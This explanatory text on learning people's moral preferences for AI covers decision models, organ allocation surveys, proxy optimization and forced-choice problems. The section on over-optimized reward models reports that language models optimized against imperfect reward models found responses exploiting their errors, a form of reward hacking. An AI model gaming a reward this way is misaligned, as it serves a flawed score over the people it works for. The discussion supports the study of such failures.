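In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tried to build such habits into a model. The model first edits each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to whether the patient has any, counting each additional year for less, or ignoring the feature. It then combines the edited features and compares the two patients.

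The model rests on axioms about H(x, y), the probability that a person chooses x over y:

- Complementarity: H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x), so the order in which the options appear makes no difference.
- Weak transitivity: H(x, y) and H(y, z) together determine H(x, z), through some continuous function.
- Codomain span: for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that it beats with that probability.
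- Noninteractive compositionality: if two changes affect different features of an option, the effects of each change alone determine the effect of both together.
- Conditionally interactive compositionality: the same holds for changes to all features outside a chosen set, such as the patient's age, which may alter how the others count.

Cousins and colleagues prove that under the first three axioms every option has a score h, and

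H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model is one example. If noninteractive compositionality also holds, the score splits into a separate function for each feature:

h(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d).

Each function can have steps or bends, and linear utility is the special case in which every function is a straight line. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth allows the functions to change with the patient's age or another chosen feature. The model still adds up the feature values, but only after the functions have edited them.

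These axioms are weaker than the classical ones, as Cousins and colleagues say, but they still exclude one of the shortcuts from the interviews. A person might ignore differences in waiting time of two years or less. She is then indifferent between patients who have waited zero and two years, and between patients who have waited two and four, but she prefers the patient who has waited four years to the one who has waited none. If every patient has a single score, the first two ties imply that the patients who have waited zero and four years also tie. The fitted model edits each patient's features separately, so it cannot represent a rule about the difference between patients.

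The researchers tested the model on Boerstler and colleagues' kidney data, which came from one study of 15 people and another of 40. They fitted the model to each person separately, using 70% of the answers to predict the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. They also simulated five decision-makers that followed rules like those from the interviews and made 1,000 choices each. The table shows the average share of choices that each of several models predicted correctly.

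| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model did no better than the linear one in the first study and one percentage point better in the second, with standard deviations of five or six points. The neural network and random forest, whose workings are hard to inspect, did worse than both. The two-stage model did clearly better only for simulated people whom the researchers had programmed to use thresholds and similar rules. Even for these simulated people, a standard additive model with flexible curves came within a point of it.

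The main advantage of the two-stage model is therefore that it reveals more about how a person decides. For one participant, it was 78% accurate, compared with 76% for the linear model. In both models, dependents and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly counted. Only the two-stage model also showed that the first dependent counted for far more than the second, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand or trust such models.

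People may often mention thresholds even when including them in a model makes little difference to its accuracy. Over a narrow range, a straight line approximates a step or a curve well because they rise in the same direction, and errors occur mainly in close calls. But a system that searches many options for the highest score is likely to find some outside that range. If a survey showed patients with at most two dependents and the fitted model counted each dependent as five extra years, a patient with eight dependents would receive the equivalent of 40 extra years, which a respondent who cared only whether a patient had dependents would reject.

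### When the choice of questions relies on a false model

Choosing each question in light of earlier answers, known as active learning, makes it possible to learn linear weights from a few dozen answers, but it can also prevent researchers from noticing that the weights are not linear. The earlier respondent, who treats having any dependents as worth eight years, would choose a patient with no dependents who would gain 20 years over one with two dependents who would gain 10, by 20 to 18. If her weights were linear, this choice would mean that one dependent is worth less than five years, and she would also choose the patient with no dependents and 20 years over one with a single dependent and 14 years. A program that assumes linear weights would therefore skip that second question, because its answer is already implied. In fact she would choose the patient with the dependent, 22 to 20. That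 answer would have shown that no linear weights fit her, and a program that chose pairs at random might have asked the question.

In their 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues compared two active methods with random questions. One method picks the pair that is closest to a tie under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps a probability distribution over possible preferences and picks the question expected to be most informative. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions about options with 3 to 15 features, and every method then fitted a linear model. The researchers tested the fitted models on 1,000 new comparisons per person and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

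They also simulated people who violated the linear assumption in three ways. Some used a small decision tree, which is a set of if-then rules. With few features, active learning then did about as well as random questions or worse, and with many features the Bayesian method was only marginally better. Others had interactions between features. Active learning kept its advantage when there were few interactions, but accuracy fell as their number grew. The last group used features that the program was not given. As more features were missing, every method became less accurate and active learning helped less.

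Random errors harmed active learning less than a wrong model of how people decide. When the simulated people were more likely to slip on close calls, the Bayesian method still beat random questions, even at high levels of noise. When their weights varied from question to question, the advantage almost disappeared. Active learning also suffered if a person's weights changed partway through, because it had chosen its earlier questions to suit the old weights. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did the same as or worse than random questions.

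These people were simulated, and nobody knows how far real moral judgments depart from linearity in the ways Keswani and colleagues tested. Logistic regression performed well on Boerstler and colleagues' data, which suggests that for many people the departure is modest, at least in surveys about a few features. Adding some random questions is an easy precaution. The heart study ended with ten random questions, so its researchers could measure how often the weights were wrong.

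### What happens to considerations left off the list

The simulation of people with hidden features shows that omissions make predictions less accurate. The damage can be far greater when a system optimizes the result. Some omissions are unavoidable. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue that anyone with limited time and computing power has to trade off how many people and interests to represent against how thoroughly to reason about them.

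*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a world with L attributes that a person cares about. Her utility rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, and every attribute has a minimum possible level. A system maximizes a proxy, an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The paper's first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could raise its score by shifting some resources from an omitted attribute to one in the proxy.

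This need not be bad. If a person's true utility is x + 2y and x + y cannot exceed 5, a system that maximizes only y still reaches the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the result must be bad. Suppose that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u. Then, for any u and any proxy that omits an attribute, full optimization of the proxy eventually pushes true utility down to u or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Without compactness, this does not hold for some proxies.

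The condition holds, for example, if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, each attribute has diminishing returns relative to its cost, those returns eventually shrink to nothing, and the cost of an extra unit never gets close to zero. Diminishing returns are a natural assumption about many values. An extra hour of leisure matters more to someone who has one hour than to someone who has ten.

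Suppose a person cares about two goods and has

u = ln a + ln b, with a + b = 10.

The best split is (5, 5). A system that maximizes only a moves everything it can from b to a:

| a | b | u |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

In the last step, the system raises its own objective by less than 1%, and the person loses about 2.3, more than in any earlier step. If b could fall to zero, the loss would have no limit.

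Early results can be misleading. If the system starts at (1, 9), where u is 2.20, maximizing a raises u until the system reaches (5, 5) and lowers it after that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in an invented recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the service optimizes only the first two, total utility rises, levels off and then drops. Optimizing any other pair also eventually leads to a loss.

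In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out two weaknesses in the second theorem. First, real minimums may not be low enough for the harm to occur. If b cannot fall below 1 in the example, u stops falling at 2.20, and a person who started at (0.5, 9.5), where u is 1.56, ends up better off. Second, the theorem excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail there too.

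Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. In the example with a floor of 1, the condition holds for someone who starts at (5, 5) but not for someone who starts at (0.5, 9.5). Whenever it holds, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem implies that full optimization leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. The condition is easier to check against people's judgments because it needs only a ranking of states, not a utility scale. Like the original theorems, it concerns only the end result of optimization, not how soon the harm begins.

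### Over-optimized reward models

Reward models for chatbots show a similar rise and fall. Neth cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. As optimization went on, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

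The theorems don't fully explain this result, because the smaller models weren't given a shorter list of attributes. They learned an imperfect copy of the large model's scores, and optimization found responses on which the copy was wrong. Neth notes that a proxy can go wrong by combining the right features in the wrong way, or by tracking something merely correlated with what people value. A linear model of a person who thinks in thresholds combines features in the wrong way, so it can fail under optimization even if its list of features is complete.

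In 2026, work on rubrics still treated reward hacking as a danger for both opaque scores and written criteria. Neth expects the danger to grow as developers apply more computing power to optimization and as more people depend on the same systems.

### Limiting optimization and allowing for uncertainty

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Starting from (3, 5), with two units of resources unused, the system could raise a to 5 without changing b, and u would rise from 2.71 to 3.22. This is hard to do because the system has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

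They also consider letting people revise the objective as the system works, based on how much utility an extra unit of each attribute adds relative to the resources it takes. At (8, 2) this is 1/8 for a and 1/2 for b, so people would tell the system to pursue b instead. If the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, an objective that includes the attributes that currently matter most guarantees an improvement. If the system also keeps all other attributes fixed and the objective always includes the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, the process converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all this would have little need for a proxy.

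Neth's own suggestion is to optimize the best available proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and look for a better one. This requires less information, because people need only notice the direction of change, not its size. It may not find the best outcome, and it works only if people can switch the system off. Chatbot developers already limit optimization in another way, by penalizing drift from the starting model. Freedman and colleagues limited it more strictly in their kidney program, using the program's scores only to break ties.

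Another approach is to treat the weights as uncertain. After the first two questions, the respondent's weight for a dependent could have been anywhere from five to eight years. A system that keeps this whole range can use it to determine when another question would be useful. But keeping the range doesn't by itself make the system more cautious. With a linear utility, an option's average score across the possible weights equals its score under the average weight, so a system that maximizes the average score behaves as if it were certain of the average weight.

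Minimax regret uses the range differently. For each option, the system finds the possible weights under which choosing it would be the biggest mistake, and measures how far it would fall short of the best option. It then picks the option with the smallest such shortfall:

maximum regret of x = max over w of [max over y of u(y; w) − u(x; w)].

Here u(x; w) is the score of option x if the true weights are w. Suppose the respondent's range applies to three patients and each score is measured in years of life.

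| Patient | Score if a dependent is worth 5 | Score if a dependent is worth 8 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years, no dependents | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 19 years, one dependent | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| 6 years, three dependents | 21 | 30 | 4 |

At the midpoint of 6.5, the patient with one dependent and the patient with three tie at 25.5. Minimax regret selects the patient with one dependent, because that choice is never more than three years worse than the best one.

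Zilberstein and colleagues chose not to rely on this method for hearts because they wanted weights that planners could reuse as the supply of donors and the available policies changed, and low regret for one set of options doesn't guarantee low regret for another. The guarantee also depends on the range being right. If the respondent thinks in thresholds, her view may not correspond to any weight between five and eight. Minimax regret also can't account for considerations that the designers left out. Freedman and colleagues left dependents out of their kidney study, so dependents would have a weight of zero in every version of the function that their system could evaluate.

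## Asking about single cases, overall results or whole rules

Most of the questions so far have been about a single case, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. But a designer has to choose a rule that will decide every case. To ask about that choice more directly, researchers can ask which overall results people want from a system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or shorter journeys for donated organs. They can also ask how the rule should behave across cases, such as whether it must treat two patients alike when they differ only in race.

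The same person's answers to these questions can conflict. A respondent might pick the younger patient in every pair, then object when she learns that a system built on her answers gives almost no kidneys to people over 60. Neither answer is necessarily a mistake, because she saw only two patients at a time and could not see the combined effect of her choices.

### How US lung allocation got its weights

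The United States used to sort candidates for donor lungs into 36 classes, by features such as age, blood type and distance from the donor, and rank people only within a class. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, give the example of a very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor who could not move ahead of a less urgent one 249 nautical miles away, because the class ended at 250. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's allocation policy, replaced the classes with a score out of 100.

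To find weights for the score, the network ran a survey using the analytic hierarchy process. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or family members. They compared six attributes of a candidate two at a time, deciding which should count for more and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). The average participant took eight minutes.

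The method treats these ratings as ratios. Suppose a respondent gives urgency a rating of 2 over being under 18, being under 18 a 3 over a short distance, and urgency a 6 over a short distance. Her answers are consistent, because 2 × 3 = 6, and weights of 60% for urgency, 30% for being under 18 and 10% for a short distance reproduce them exactly. If she had given urgency only a 4 over a short distance, no weights would match all three answers. The standard calculation would then give compromise weights of about 56%, 32% and 12%.

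The table compares the survey's weights with those of the old policy and the final score.

| Attribute of the candidate | Old policy | Survey | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (short expected survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Age (under 18 in the survey and final score) | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Blood type and other biology that makes matching hard | 5% | 18% | 15% |
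| Having donated an organ | none | 11% | 5% |
| Efficient placement, mainly a short distance | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The survey column gives equal weight to six groups of respondents. The figures for the old policy come from a points formula fitted to past rankings of candidates for adult donors' lungs. In those rankings, adults had an advantage because of their age.

The old policy's 81% weight for distance shows how hard such weights are to interpret. Alcorn explains that the figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a transplant. Over more realistic distances, the weight would be much smaller. A weight has a definite meaning only for a specified range, but the survey asked whether urgency matters more than distance without specifying how much urgency or how many miles.

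The final score does specify the ranges. Each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 100 on every attribute, and the score is the weighted sum of these ratings. Urgency has a weight of 0.25, so an urgency rating of 75.608 contributes 18.902 points. The network's lung committee chose how to convert facts about a patient into ratings. It made the scale for urgency a curve, so that one day less to live adds more points for someone with four days left than for someone with a hundred. These curves can change who gets a lung as much as the weights can, but the survey covered only the weights.

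### Correcting the weights with simulations

According to a meeting summary from OPTN (2020), the survey results can help inform the weights. The committee also used computer simulations to test different weights, rather than simply adopting the survey results. In the simulations, a weight of more than 10% on blood type could leave patients with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B, while a weight of about 5% did most to even out their chances. The committee cut the weight for past donors to 5%, partly because past donors very rarely need a lung and partly because a higher weight would have meant reducing the weight of another attribute.

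The committee compared six sets of weights for urgency and survival after a transplant. The simulation produced 435 deaths on the waiting list under the old policy, 260 when each attribute got 25%, and 231 when urgency got twice the weight of later survival. The committee chose equal weights because they led to the highest combined survival before and after transplants. Miller and Alcorn also cite the survey in support of this choice. They say respondents wanted about a quarter of the score on each attribute, but the figures in the table are 18% and 19%.

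*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) describes early national and multicenter analyses of the new system, which found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The simulations had correctly predicted fewer deaths but wrongly predicted a lower transplant rate per year of waiting.

### Means and ends

Zilberstein and colleagues object that asking people about patients or their attributes confuses means with ends. The number of points for blood type, for example, is a means, and to choose it well, a respondent would have to predict how it would affect waiting times and deaths across thousands of transplants. They think people should say what they want the system to achieve, and a computer should work out how to achieve it.

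The lung committee's experience supports this. People who gave a high weight to biology may well have wanted hard-to-match patients to have a fair chance, but it took a simulation to find the weight that would do this without disadvantaging others. One survey respondent made a similar objection, writing that the choice between urgency and survival after a transplant "shouldn't be framed as an either-or" because what matters is the difference between survival with and without the transplant. Even with its simulations, the committee had to trade one goal against another, and by choosing equal weights it accepted 29 more simulated deaths on the waiting list for better survival overall. Miller and Alcorn report that most public comments on the network's 2021 proposal supported these two weights, though some people wanted survival after a transplant to count for less because it is harder to predict.

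Some attributes, however, are not means to a further result. Someone may think that past donors have earned priority, regardless of whether rewarding them saves lives. A survey about survival rates and distances couldn't capture that view. People may also care whether they can check a decision. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* favors the composite score partly because everyone can see how its attributes weigh against one another. The heart policy that Zilberstein and colleagues built relies partly on a neural network, which would be much harder to explain to a patient who did not get a heart.

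### The heart transplant study

In one of the heart study's comparisons of sets of results, option A gained 9.7 years of life per donor heart and option B gained 10.4. Option B also had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. The screen showed each difference as a rate and as a number of people, years or miles, so respondents knew how much of one result they were giving up for another. The options did not have to be achievable with the current supply of hearts, because the weights were meant to be reusable.

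Twenty-six people finished, and another 22 started but quit. The fitted weights correctly predicted 75.8% of answers to the ten extra questions, and many of the errors were on close calls. Accuracy rises to 91.2% if an error counts only when the fitted scores favor the wrong option by more than 0.1.

Half of the respondents also explained some of their choices in writing, so the researchers could test whether the linear formula was missing something. They gave three language models each person's earlier answers and explanations and had the models predict the ten extra answers. The linear formula got 82.3% right for these 13 people. The best language model got 73.1%, or 79.2% when it also received the formula's prediction. That last score is only four answers out of 130 below the formula's, and two of the three models were small, so the explanations may still contain something the formula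 missed, even though they did not help these models.

The table shows the average weights and the simulated results of three policies. The "greedy" policy gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years, and the optimized policy is designed to maximize the elicited function.

| Result | Weight | Current policy | Greedy policy | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
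| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate for hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles traveled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score on the elicited function | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |
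| Score relative to perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Each weight applies to the full range of its result. Life years ran from 5 to 22 per heart, and survival on the waiting list from 50% to 100%. Ten more percentage points of survival are therefore worth 0.28 × 10/50 = 0.056, about the same as 2.6 more life years per heart.

The scores in the last two rows are calculated with the elicited function itself, so a good optimizer could have scored 0.95 even if the researchers had elicited the wrong weights. The greedy policy reached 0.92 without using anyone's answers, and life years account for about nine tenths of the optimized policy's lead over the current one. The answers made more difference to who received the hearts. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimized one raised the transplant rate in disadvantaged communities by 5.4 percentage points and yielded only 0.11 fewer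 life years per heart.

The ratios also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 0.1 to every policy's score would not change which policy is better or by how much, but it would raise the current policy's ratio from 0.66 to 0.72. The life years are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else.

The 75.8% figure is the better test of the elicitation because it compares the weights with people's own choices. But it covers only 26 people from academic communities, 14 with doctorates and 15 living in the US Northeast. Patients waiting for a heart, or surgeons deciding whether to accept one, might weigh the results differently.

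### Priorities that apply to a whole rule

Some views about fairness are hard to learn from single cases even if people answer perfectly. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities for how a decision rule should behave. A decision rule F is a complete policy that gives an answer in every case. Each priority j gives every rule a score u_j(F) and has a weight ω_j, and the weighted total is

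U(F) = ω₁u₁(F) + ω₂u₂(F) + … + ω_m u_m(F).

To connect this to a question about one case, Flanigan and Si "project" a rule onto the case. They take a rule F, change its answer in case x to y, and leave its answers in all other cases alone. The result is written F_{x→y}. A priority's reason to choose y over y′ in case x is then

Δ_j(F) = u_j(F_{x→y}) − u_j(F_{x→y′}).

For a priority such as saving the most people, this difference is the same whatever the rule does elsewhere. Flanigan and Si call such priorities perfectly separable. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model and related models describe exactly the people who are never undecided and whose priorities are all perfectly separable.

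Three common ideas about fairness are not separable:

- Proportionality: each group should receive, or suffer, a set share of the total benefit or harm.
- Egalitarianism: the rule should do as well as possible for whoever ends up worst off in the long run.
- Equal treatment: if two cases differ only in something like a patient's race, the rule should decide them the same way.

In each of these, the right answer in one case depends on what happens in others. For example, giving a kidney to a patient from one group can make the shares more or less proportional, depending on who gets the other kidneys.

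Suppose a rule has to allocate two kidneys, choosing each time between a patient from the north and one from the south. Under an egalitarian priority, the rule scores 1 if each region gets one kidney and 0 if one region gets both. A researcher asks where the first kidney should go.

| Where the second kidney goes | Score if the first goes north | Score if the first goes south | Reason to choose north |
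|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| South | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The question doesn't mention the second kidney. If the respondent gives both possibilities equal weight, her reasons cancel out and her egalitarianism has no effect on her answer. The same happens when the researcher asks about the second kidney. Flanigan and Si call a priority "perfectly inseparable" if its reasons cancel exactly like this in every case.

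Now suppose that egalitarianism has 90% of her weight. The other 10% goes to a separable priority that favors northern patients, perhaps because they gain slightly more years, and its score is the share of kidneys that go north. Sending one kidney to each region scores

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95,

and sending both north scores

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

But in each single case, the only reason left is the small one favoring the north. So she tends to answer "north" both times, and a system fitted to her answers sends both kidneys north. That rule scores 0.1 by her own priorities, close to the worst possible score of 0.

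Asking her more questions of this kind would not help. Flanigan and Si prove that removing all of a person's perfectly inseparable priorities from the model, rescaling the other weights and adjusting the noise level gives a new model that fits the answers to every single-case comparison exactly as well. Researchers therefore cannot identify the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority from such answers, because any weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1 is consistent with them.

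In the example, the strength of the respondent's preference for north is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For someone who cares only about the northern patients' extra years, it is 0.5, ten times as strong. If the second person's answers are noisier, so that each point of difference has a tenth of the effect, the two choose north equally often. Researchers then get identical data from both, even though one cares mostly about equality and the other doesn't care about it at all.

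When the reasons cancel only partly, the answers contain some information about the priority, but a standard model can represent it wrongly. Suppose another respondent wants 60% of kidneys to go north and 40% south, and loses points for the squared distance from each target. An even split scores −0.02, sending both north scores −0.32 and sending both south scores −0.72. If the second kidney goes south, sending the first north improves the score by 0.70. If the second goes north, sending the first north worsens the score by 0.30. On average, north is better by 0.20. The respondent therefore favors north for each kidney, and a standard model fitted to these answers would send every kidney north, though this respondent would much prefer an even split.

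The theorem assumes that people give no background rule special importance when they answer. Real respondents may picture the system they know. If the egalitarian respondent believes that southern patients usually lose out, she may answer "south" both times. Her egalitarianism then affects her answers, but a standard model represents it as a preference for southern patients and sends both kidneys south. Exact cancellation is also a special case, which Flanigan and Si prove for small, symmetrical examples. Their broader result is that when there are at least three possible recipients, and each benefits only from receiving something, an egalitarian can have reasons to choose either option in every comparison.

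### Whether questions about results solve the problem

Questions about overall results can reveal preferences that choices between single cases don't show. If a researcher asks the egalitarian respondent whether she would rather send one kidney to each region or both north, she can choose the even split. The heart study similarly included questions about transplant rates for disadvantaged groups, which a person comparing two individual patients never sees.

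But the researcher still has to describe the results in the right terms. Suppose the description gives the north's share and the south's share, and the fitted function is linear. Whatever the weights, an even split then scores exactly halfway between sending both kidneys north and sending both south, so it can never score higher than both. To represent the respondent's view, the description needs another result, such as the share of whichever region gets less. The heart study's function has this limitation. Each additional percentage point in the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities adds the same amount to the score, even if their rate is already higher than everyone else's.

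Equal treatment is harder to detect in overall results. A rule could accept a white patient and reject an otherwise identical Black patient in one pair of cases, then do the reverse in another pair. The two groups' transplant rates could be equal even though the rule violated equal treatment both times. Researchers could add to the list of results the share of matched pairs in which the rule treats both patients alike, but they would first have to know that people care about equal treatment.

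People could avoid the problem by comparing complete rules, but there are too many rules, and each is too long to read. A system that makes just 20 choices between two patients could follow any of 2²⁰ (more than a million) rules. People therefore need some kind of summary, and statistics about results are only one option. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words first, then using comparisons to estimate the weights. This could help with the respondent who wants a 60–40 split, because researchers who know her priority can interpret her answers correctly. It would not be enough for a perfectly inseparable priority, because single-case comparisons cannot reveal its weight even when researchers know it exists.

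## Forced choices, indecision and values people refuse to trade

A utility function scores every option, so fitting one to someone's moral judgments assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. A forced choice also rules out ties, because people can't answer "equal", "neither" or "I cannot decide". People who have to choose between two patients may have no judgment to report, and what a system should learn from their answers depends on why they have none.

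### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a second respondent considers the two kidney patients, A (20 years, no dependents) and B (10 years, two dependents). He has thought hard and can't call either choice better. It is tempting to conclude that he finds them equally good. The small-improvement argument tests this by adding a patient A+, who is exactly like A but would gain 21 years:

1. Giving the kidney to A is neither better nor worse than giving it to B.
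2. Giving it to A+ is better than giving it to A.
3. Giving it to A+ is not better than giving it to B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A is also better than anything exactly as good as A. Premise 2 is hard to deny if years of life count at all. Premise 3 assumes that someone torn between A and B would still be torn if A were slightly improved. No utility function can represent this indecision, because if u(A) = u(B), then u(A+) > u(B), even if the improvement is a single day.

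According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Luce, whose choice axiom underlies the Bradley–Terry model, presented a version of the argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Joseph Raz later applied it to value, using the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still would not seem better than the musical one. Raz concluded that such options are incommensurable, a word he used interchangeably with "incomparable".

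Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, instead argues that there is a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls "on a par". Applied to the patients, her argument starts with someone who has no dependents and would gain only a month, and whose claim is clearly weaker than B's. This patient's gain is then increased one month at a time until it reaches 20 years, like A's. Chang holds that such a small change in one respect can't turn comparable options into incomparable ones. A and B must then be comparable, and since none of the usual three relations holds, they are on a par. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else.

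Vagueness may also explain the original argument. Some people are borderline cases of "bald", and counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are bald. John Broome and others think "better" has borderline cases too, so that A is better than B, worse than B or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument can't distinguish this situation from real incomparability. The respondent may also not know enough, and might see that B has the stronger claim if he learned more about B's dependents.

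Surveys have a problem however this dispute is resolved, because even if every pair of patients has a true ranking, a respondent who can't find it must still choose one of them. The dispute matters more for deciding what to do next. Researchers can supply any facts the respondent lacks, but if "better" is vague or the patients are on a par, more facts won't help, and a single exact weight for dependents will be more precise than his view.

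### What an undecided answer can mean

An indifferent respondent sees no overall difference that matters between patients A and B, so one more year for A would tip him towards A. A conflicted respondent sees strong reasons on both sides and hasn't decided between them, though time or advice might help. Someone who judges the patients incomparable has finished deliberating, and one more year for A won't change his judgement, though twenty more might. Someone who refuses on moral grounds objects to the comparison itself, perhaps because he thinks nobody should rank patients by their families, and no number of years will change his answer. A respondent may also want to toss a coin because he holds the moral view that this is the fair way to treat two people with strong claims.

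In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested the common assumption that undecided people see the options as equal. They showed two groups the same 15 pairs of kidney patients, described by age, drinking and number of dependents. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient from each pair. The 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin", and did so 275 times out of 930.

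If the coin-flippers saw the patients as equal, each flip should count as half a vote for each patient, which gives the more popular patients 77% of the vote. If the coin-flippers leaned the same way as everyone else, researchers could drop the flips, which gives 89%. The people who had to choose gave the popular patients 83%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses, though their test overstated the certainty of this result because it counted each person's 15 answers as independent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who would have flipped a coin chose the popular patient when forced, which is more than the 50% expected from random choices but less than the 89% among the others.

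For one pair of patients, 54 people in the group that had to choose picked one patient and 6 picked the other. In the group that could also flip a coin, 35 people flipped it, 22 chose the more popular patient and 5 chose the other. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers would give the more popular patient nine times the worth of the other, although most people who could flip a coin did so. McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most would rather flip a coin. One plausible explanation is that people will use a difference of one drink to break a tie, but most don't think it should decide who lives.

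### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Some people refuse a trade-off no matter what amounts are involved. In 1997, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term "protected values" for values that people resist trading for other values, especially money. In five experiments, they found that people who resisted a trade-off also tended to treat the amount at stake as irrelevant, to feel angry at the idea of the trade, and to care about their own role in the trade as well as its result.

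In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people judge others who consider such trades. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on saving a sick child or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned the administrator for choosing the hospital. Even when the administrator saved the child, they thought less of the decision if it took a long time. When the choice was between two sick children, they approved of taking time. Tetlock calls a trade of life for money "taboo" and a trade of one life for another "tragic".

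Kidney surveys ask about tragic trade-offs, while IDinsight asked about taboo ones, between lives and cash. Some of the people who always chose the extra life may rank a life above any amount of money, which violates continuity but not completeness. Others may hold a view like the one Raz describes, on which there is no ranking. People typically feel indignant if someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz denies that this shows companionship is worth more than money, since people who gave up companionship for money would then be acting against reason. On his account, believing that companionship and money can't be compared is part of being capable of companionship. Chang objects that whether two values are comparable would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

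Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people often gave up an absolute refusal after thinking of cases in which the benefits might justify the trade. People were also more willing to trade when the harm was small or unlikely. These findings suggest that a survey shouldn't record every "never" as an infinite weight. But people can back down because of pressure as well as reflection, so the later answer isn't automatically the right one. IDinsight also found in its 2025 pilots that careful questioning doesn't always change minds.

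### The dispute over the Moral Machine

Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine's forced choices concealed a widespread wish for equal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight direct questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single feature such as gender. Roughly half had to say which group to save, and the rest could also answer that the car should treat both equally. On gender, 87.7% of those forced to choose saved women over men, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except whether to save more people or fewer.

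These figures are compatible because people who think gender shouldn't count still have to break the tie, and most break it in the same direction. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a survey that forces people to choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might show a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want racist cars on the road.

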